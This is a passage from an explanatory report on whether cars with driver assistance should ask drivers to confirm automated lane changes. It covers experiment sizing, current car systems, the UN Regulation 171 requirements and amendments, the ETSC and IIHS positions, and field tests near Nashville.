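Here *q* is the share of wrong lane changes that go ahead, *m* is the number of wrong proposals each driver gets, and *r* is the correlation between decisions by the same driver. Setting *q* to 50% gives the largest and therefore safest answer. The table uses a correlation of 0.3, which a small pilot study should check.

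| Wrong proposals per driver | Drivers per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 175 |
| 3 | 93 |
| 6 | 73 |
| 12 | 63 |

Giving each driver six wrong proposals instead of one greatly reduces the number of drivers the experiment needs. Another six would reduce it only slightly and would make the car seem hopelessly unreliable. With 292 drivers, 73 in each group, the experiment could compare any two groups, including the two that show the effect of confirmation without a reason. It would have a 98% chance of detecting a 15-point average effect of confirmation. However, it could reliably detect whether giving a reason changes that effect only if the change was about 21 points or more.

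This sample would be far larger than those in existing studies. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) lists having only 59 participants for three conditions as a limitation, and the Tongji experiment had 30. If one driver in ten failed to return, the researchers would have to recruit about 325 people for nearly 1,000 sessions. At eight sessions a day, one simulator would be in use for about six months, so several laboratories would probably have to share the work.

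Part of the test could then move to a closed track. Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues (2021), in *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations*, surprised 41 drivers with a one-metre gym ball that crossed in front of them, both in a simulator and in a real car on a track. For lane changes, the surprise could be a soft dummy car approaching from behind. It would also be worth copying a precaution from *Correspondence between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance* (Aksan, Hacker and colleagues, 2016), in which the driving instructor who scored people's errors on the road did not know how they had performed in the simulator.

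## Confirmation in cars on the road and in the rules

Cars on sale already differ in whether they ask the driver before changing lanes, and some let the driver choose. Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot, which follows a route on highways, at first required drivers to confirm every lane change it proposed. In April 2019, Tesla added a setting to turn this confirmation off. For the Tesla driver in the interviews described earlier, an update instead introduced the request for confirmation.

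The BMW 5 Series launched in 2023 can propose a lane change, which the driver confirms by looking in the side mirror. Among the Tsukuba drivers who confirmed by pressing yes, nearly a third had not looked in the mirror first.

Ford's BlueCruise launched in 2021 without automated lane changes. Version 1.2 added lane changes that the driver requests by tapping the indicator, and the system can suggest one when the car is stuck behind slow traffic. Ford later added lane changes that the system starts on its own. GM's Super Cruise can also move out to pass a slower vehicle without the driver's confirmation. Both are Level 2 systems, so the driver has to watch the road however a lane change starts.

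### What a car must do when it asks

UN Regulation 171 sets the conditions for approving such systems, which UNECE calls driver control assistance systems. It applies in countries including Japan and the members of the European Union, but not in the United States. The 2024 text distinguishes three kinds of manoeuvre.

| Kind of manoeuvre | What has to happen first | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
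| Driver-initiated | The driver commands it, without a prior request from the car | The car stays in lane |
| Driver-confirmed | The driver acknowledges the car's proposal | The car stays in lane |
| System-initiated | The driver gets enough notice to react | The car changes lane |

A tap on the indicator is therefore a command if the driver thought of the lane change, but a confirmation if the car suggested it, in which case stricter rules apply.

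The driver is responsible in all three cases, including when the car acts on its own. The car must be designed to follow national traffic rules in manoeuvres it starts, but it doesn't have to ensure that a manoeuvre the driver commands is legal. UNECE concedes that cars may not be able to comply fully even in driver-confirmed and system-initiated manoeuvres, because traffic rules differ so much between countries, and it relies on the driver to make up for any shortfall.

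The car needs a justifiable reason to propose a lane change. It may not propose one that would cross a line it isn't allowed to cross, or one that its data show would make other road users brake unreasonably or swerve. It must show the request with a specific visual signal and give the driver enough time to answer. This is confirmation in the strict sense, because the car must not change lanes unless the driver confirms.

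A yes is not enough to start the manoeuvre either. The car must first establish that:

- nothing is blocking the target lane
- the reason for the lane change still exists
- it can settle into stable control in the new lane
- it expects to finish before coming to a standstill, unless stopping is necessary for navigation or to give way
- the new lane is within the limits of what the system can handle.

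Muslim and colleagues did not mention this second check in their description of the Tsukuba software. A car approved under these rules can't pull out just because the driver pressed a button six seconds after the question appeared. If it abandons a lane change that has already begun, for instance after the indicator has come on, it must alert the driver with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. But the requirements for driver-confirmed manoeuvres don't specify when the driver's confirmation expires, so a manufacturer has to decide how long the car may wait for a gap.

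The rules require a reason for the proposed manoeuvre, but the car only has to display the manoeuvre itself, so a bare "Change lane?" is enough. The Tongji experiment did not include this design.

### Where the driver has to look

The rules prevent some of the careless confirmations seen in simulators. A camera has to monitor the driver's gaze or head position, and the car must not start a manoeuvre if it detects that the driver is disengaged. If the car temporarily can't tell where the driver is looking, it must not leave its lane. This solves the problem of the Ulm drivers whose eyes the tracker kept losing, but it also blocks some lane changes that would have been fine.

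The 2024 text doesn't treat the dashboard as an area relevant to driving. Read literally, this means that a driver who presses yes while still looking at the request counts as disengaged, and the car has to wait until they have looked up for at least 200 milliseconds. Looking at the road ahead is enough. Manufacturers specify which areas are relevant and when, so a manufacturer could presumably require a look in the mirror before a lane change, but the rules for confirmation don't require it.

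A driver may also look at the road without thinking about it. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems can't currently assess this directly.

A driver's lack of response must be able to trigger a lane change in one case. If the driver stops responding to warnings, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. On a highway, a car with driver-confirmed or system-initiated lane changes must then be able to move to a slower lane or an emergency lane, where possible and safe. Waiting for an unresponsive driver's approval would be pointless, and stopping in a fast lane could be worse than leaving it without approval.

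### How large the gap must be

The rules also limit how hard a lane change may make the car behind brake. Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, write the required distance as

*s* = (*v* − *u*) × 1.4 + (*v* − *u*)² / (2 × 3) + *u* × 1

Here *u* is the speed of the car changing lane and *v* the speed of the car approaching in the target lane, both in metres per second. The first term is the distance the approaching car gains during its driver's 1.4-second reaction time. The second is the distance it gains while braking at 3 metres per second squared. The third leaves a one-second gap. The reaction time drops to 0.4 seconds if the sensors have had the approaching car in full view for at least a second during the sideways movement before the car changing lane reaches the line.

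In the Tsukuba scene, with one car doing 20 km/h and the other 60, the formula gives a minimum of about 42 metres. The earlier calculation required 91 metres because it included a three-second headway and assumed that nobody would brake. With the UN minimum, each gap stays large enough for 11.2 of the 15 seconds between overtaking cars. If the car asks at a random moment in those 11.2 seconds and the driver takes six seconds to answer, the gap is still large enough 47% of the time. But the car normally has to signal for three seconds before it crosses the line, which lowers the figure to 20%. The legal minimum makes the six-second limit more workable, but after most slow answers the car would still have to wait for the next gap.

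Lane changes that the car proposes and the driver confirms have to meet a higher standard than ones the driver requests. In a driver-confirmed lane change, the car must also aim not to make the approaching vehicle slow down at all, unless the traffic makes this necessary. When the sensors detect nothing behind, the car has to assume that a vehicle is just out of range and approaching at the speed limit, or at the speed limit plus 10% (up to 130 km/h) for a driver-confirmed lane change.

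For example, take a car travelling at 80 km/h where the limit is 120. With the 0.4-second reaction time that the rules prescribe for this case, its sensors must reach about 47 metres behind it for a lane change the driver requested, and about 60 metres for one the car proposed. The distinction makes sense if drivers who think of a lane change themselves have usually looked first. It also suggests that the drafters didn't treat a driver's confirmation as a substitute for good sensors.

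### From asking to giving notice

Confirmation was only the first stage of these rules. Slides by Bocharov (2021) list the industry's requests for new rules on continuous assistance, including permission for cars to start manoeuvres themselves and for drivers to take their hands off the wheel. UNECE has since allowed both through successive series of amendments.

| Version | What it permits | Status in early October 2026 |
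|---|---|---|
| Original text | Driver-initiated and driver-confirmed manoeuvres | In force since 22 September 2024 |
| 01 series | Adds system-initiated manoeuvres and driving without requests to hold the wheel | Binding since 26 September 2025 |
| 02 series | Extends system-initiated manoeuvres to hands-off driving on motorways and hands-on driving on all roads | Adopted in June 2026, probably in effect from early 2027 |

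The original text named system-initiated manoeuvres but left their specific requirements blank. A later supplement removed the references to them to reduce the risk of misinterpretation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, 41 of the 61 countries and other parties that apply the regulation were present for the vote, and all 41 voted for the supplement.

The 01 series of amendments introduced the requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises the series as enabling system-initiated manoeuvres "and/or" skipping the requests to hold the wheel. The United Nations (2025) notified the parties of the amendments on 26 March 2025. Nobody objected within six months, so the amendments became binding.

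The 02 series passed the UN working party on automated vehicles in January 2026. According to the European Transport Safety Council's statement *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), it permits cars to overtake without explicit confirmation from the driver, either on motorways with hands off the wheel or on any type of road, including in towns, with hands on the wheel. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body with the final vote, considered the series in June, and its administrative committee adopted it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

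No official date for the 02 series to take effect seems to have appeared yet. The same committee adopted the first global rules for fully automated cars at that session, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that those will take effect in January 2027. If the 02 series follows the same six-month procedure and meets no objections, it should take effect at about the same time. A late change to the draft also means that, from 1 September 2029, countries need not accept certain approvals, presumably those granted under older versions.

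On the older ten-level scale, the change moves the car from confirmation at level 5 to something close to a veto at level 6. Under the 2024 text, the system was to give at least three seconds' notice of a manoeuvre it initiated, where possible. Drivers at Tsukuba complained that six seconds was too short to decide whether to cancel, but they had often been paying little attention, whereas these rules are written for drivers who are watching the road. Even for them, three seconds is probably too short to assess the lane behind if they haven't already checked it, though it is enough to stop a lane change that looks wrong at a glance.

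### The May 2026 amendments

A proposal of 22 May 2026 to amend the 01 series includes a requirement that drivers have sufficient time to confirm a manoeuvre. The 2024 text already contained this requirement, so it is not a new response to the problem of rushed answers. The new wording mainly removes a cross-reference, and the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) does not specify a number of seconds. Manufacturers still choose the limit and explain the timing to the authority that approves the car.

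Other parts of the proposal could affect confirmation more:

- Disengagement would block a manoeuvre only after more than two seconds.
- Looking at the dashboard would apparently count as paying attention for up to three seconds, so a driver could approve a lane change without looking up from the request.
- At speeds up to 60 km/h, a car could depart from the gap calculation if the manufacturer explained why to the authority.

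The last of these covers the situation at Tsukuba, where a car leaves a slow queue for a faster lane. It loosens the car's own check in the conditions where a driver's answer goes out of date fastest. This may be justified, because drivers in dense, slow traffic routinely merge into gaps that the formula would rule out. The working party adopted the proposal and sent it to the World Forum for a vote in November 2026.

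### The dispute over dropping the question

ETSC objects that the new rules put the marketing of features ahead of safety. It argues mainly that drivers become less attentive as systems become more capable, and that people are bad at supervising a machine for long periods and then stepping in in a split second. It adds that watching a driver's eyes can't show whether the driver is ready to act.

UNECE accepts much of this, warning in the introduction to the 2024 text that the better the system, the more likely drivers are to trust it and the less they may supervise it, and that they may even mistake it for full automation. The disagreement is about whether cameras and warnings are an adequate remedy. They should deal with the most obvious danger of a veto design, a sleeping driver, because a car that detects closed or averted eyes is not allowed to start a lane change. They help much less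 when a driver is facing forward but thinking about something else.

It is less clear that confirmation would solve that problem, because drivers at Tsukuba were about as attentive with the veto design as with confirmation. ETSC's case is stronger on responsibility. The driver is legally responsible for every manoeuvre, and without confirmation that includes manoeuvres the driver neither requested nor approved. In the flight experiments, people who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility followed more of its mistakes. A car that changes lane without being asked could easily give drivers the same feeling, even though they remain legally responsible.

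In an October 2023 paper listed among the UNECE documents, Norway asked how much automation is safe in a Level 2 system. At the January 2026 session, its representative welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but stated reservations about the rest. He said the extensions for hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring these systems too close to automated driving, in which the car does not depend on a driver's supervision.

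According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before amending them again. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each phase added new uses and wasn't meant to correct safety deficiencies. The reply explains why there were so many amendments, but it doesn't answer the question. The chair of the working party said that every regulation was expected to improve safety and that data from all delegations would be welcome. When the 02 series came up for adoption, the 01 series had been binding for only four months, so there can have been little experience with it to report.

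The published case for the change is mostly about what the technology can do. UNECE presents these systems as a way to increase comfort and reduce the driver's workload. It says the regulation fills a gap left by older rules, which needed separate requirements for each function. General requirements let a manufacturer introduce a new feature without waiting for a rule written for it. UNECE's list of documents shows that carmakers' and suppliers' associations, the European Commission and several governments, including Germany and the United Kingdom, contributed papers to the 2025 drafting, though they didn't necessarily support every permission.

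The break-even calculation gives a better argument for dropping the confirmation request if a car's proposals are almost always good. But the argument depends on knowing how often they are bad, and that figure is not public for any system on sale. ETSC complains that Europe has no central agency to monitor crashes involving assisted driving, whereas US manufacturers have to report them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It wants an EU road safety agency to investigate them independently.

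Some data may come from manufacturers. In December 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed that manufacturers report system-initiated manoeuvres made while the driver is disengaged. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the final changes to the 02 series add the words "while the driver is detected to be disengaged" to a table in the monitoring section, which suggests that at least part of the proposal was adopted.

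The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety takes the opposite position from the UN. One criterion in its ratings of safeguards for partial automation is that the driver must initiate or confirm every automated lane change. A car that uses the new UN permission would fail this criterion. When the institute published its first ratings in March 2024, it rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable. These grades also cover driver monitoring, warnings and other safeguards, so they don't measure how well confirmation works. The confirmation criterion is a judgement about keeping drivers involved and isn't based on crash rates with and without confirmation.

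### Lane changes in real traffic

The best independent road data come from a week of tests by the Joint Research Centre and Vanderbilt University in autumn 2024. Mattas and colleagues drove six cars with advanced Level 2 systems in ordinary traffic near Nashville, on a four-mile stretch of Interstate 24 covered by 276 cameras. Each car carried a safety driver and at least one passenger who took notes. They used American cars because such systems were not yet available in Europe.

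Five of the six cars changed lanes at the driver's request. Of these, car D could also suggest a lane change and carry it out after the driver confirmed it, and car E could start one by itself. The sixth car's lane-change function didn't work on that stretch of road. Mattas and colleagues don't name the models. They identified 692 lane changes, including manual ones, and fitted a curve to the sideways movement of each system.

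| Car | How automated lane changes start | Peak sideways speed | Length of the fitted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Driver's request | 0.88 m/s | 8.4 s |
| B | Driver's request | 0.77 m/s | 10.0 s |
| C | Driver's request | 0.91 m/s | 8.0 s |
| D | Driver's request or confirmation | 1.34 m/s | 5.6 s |
| E | Driver's request or by itself | 0.87 m/s | 8.9 s |

Car D, which asked for confirmation, changed lanes the fastest by far, and none of the safety drivers or passengers who took turns in it found its lane changes uncomfortable or unsafe. Confirmation probably had nothing to do with this, because each system moved sideways in almost the same way every time, even when requested, confirmed and system-initiated lane changes were grouped together. Car D's manufacturer seems to have designed it to finish lane changes quickly once there is room. This is consistent with the Tsukuba steering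 angles discussed earlier.

Only Car E allows a comparison, within the same vehicle, between lane changes requested by the driver and those initiated by the system. The system-initiated changes included more long ones. Mattas and colleagues suggest that the developer may have allowed time for the driver to realise what was happening. If so, the slower manoeuvre uses up part of the time saved by not asking the driver.

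To study safety margins, the researchers had one car change lane while another of their cars drove close by in the target lane. This produced 161 lane changes with a following car less than 100 metres away. Only cars A, B and C have enough data, because cars D and E were used in other experiments. In these three cars, every automated lane change began with a driver's request.

All three systems sometimes started a lane change with less space than the UN formula requires, and so did human drivers. The cars didn't have to comply, since the UN rules don't apply in the United States. Car C left the required space most often, but the car behind it still often had to slow down.

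One of car A's automated lane changes was much worse, forcing the driver behind to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, which is unusual on a highway. People in the cars involved said at the time that it was unsafe, and the researchers decided not to repeat it. Because the system behaves so consistently, the researchers assume its customers sometimes experience the same thing.

A human had requested that lane change, but the request didn't make it safe. The researchers were deliberately creating tight gaps, so the safety driver may have asked for a lane change that an ordinary driver would have postponed. That makes the test a little unfair to drivers but not to the software, which should have refused. In Europe, the gap rules would have required it to refuse, whether the driver had requested the lane change, confirmed it or said nothing.

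No independent field study appears to have compared the safety of confirmed and system-initiated lane changes. The Nashville data could allow a first comparison. Cars D and E made many lane changes in front of ordinary traffic that week, and Mattas and colleagues point out that researchers could use the roadside cameras to measure the gaps.
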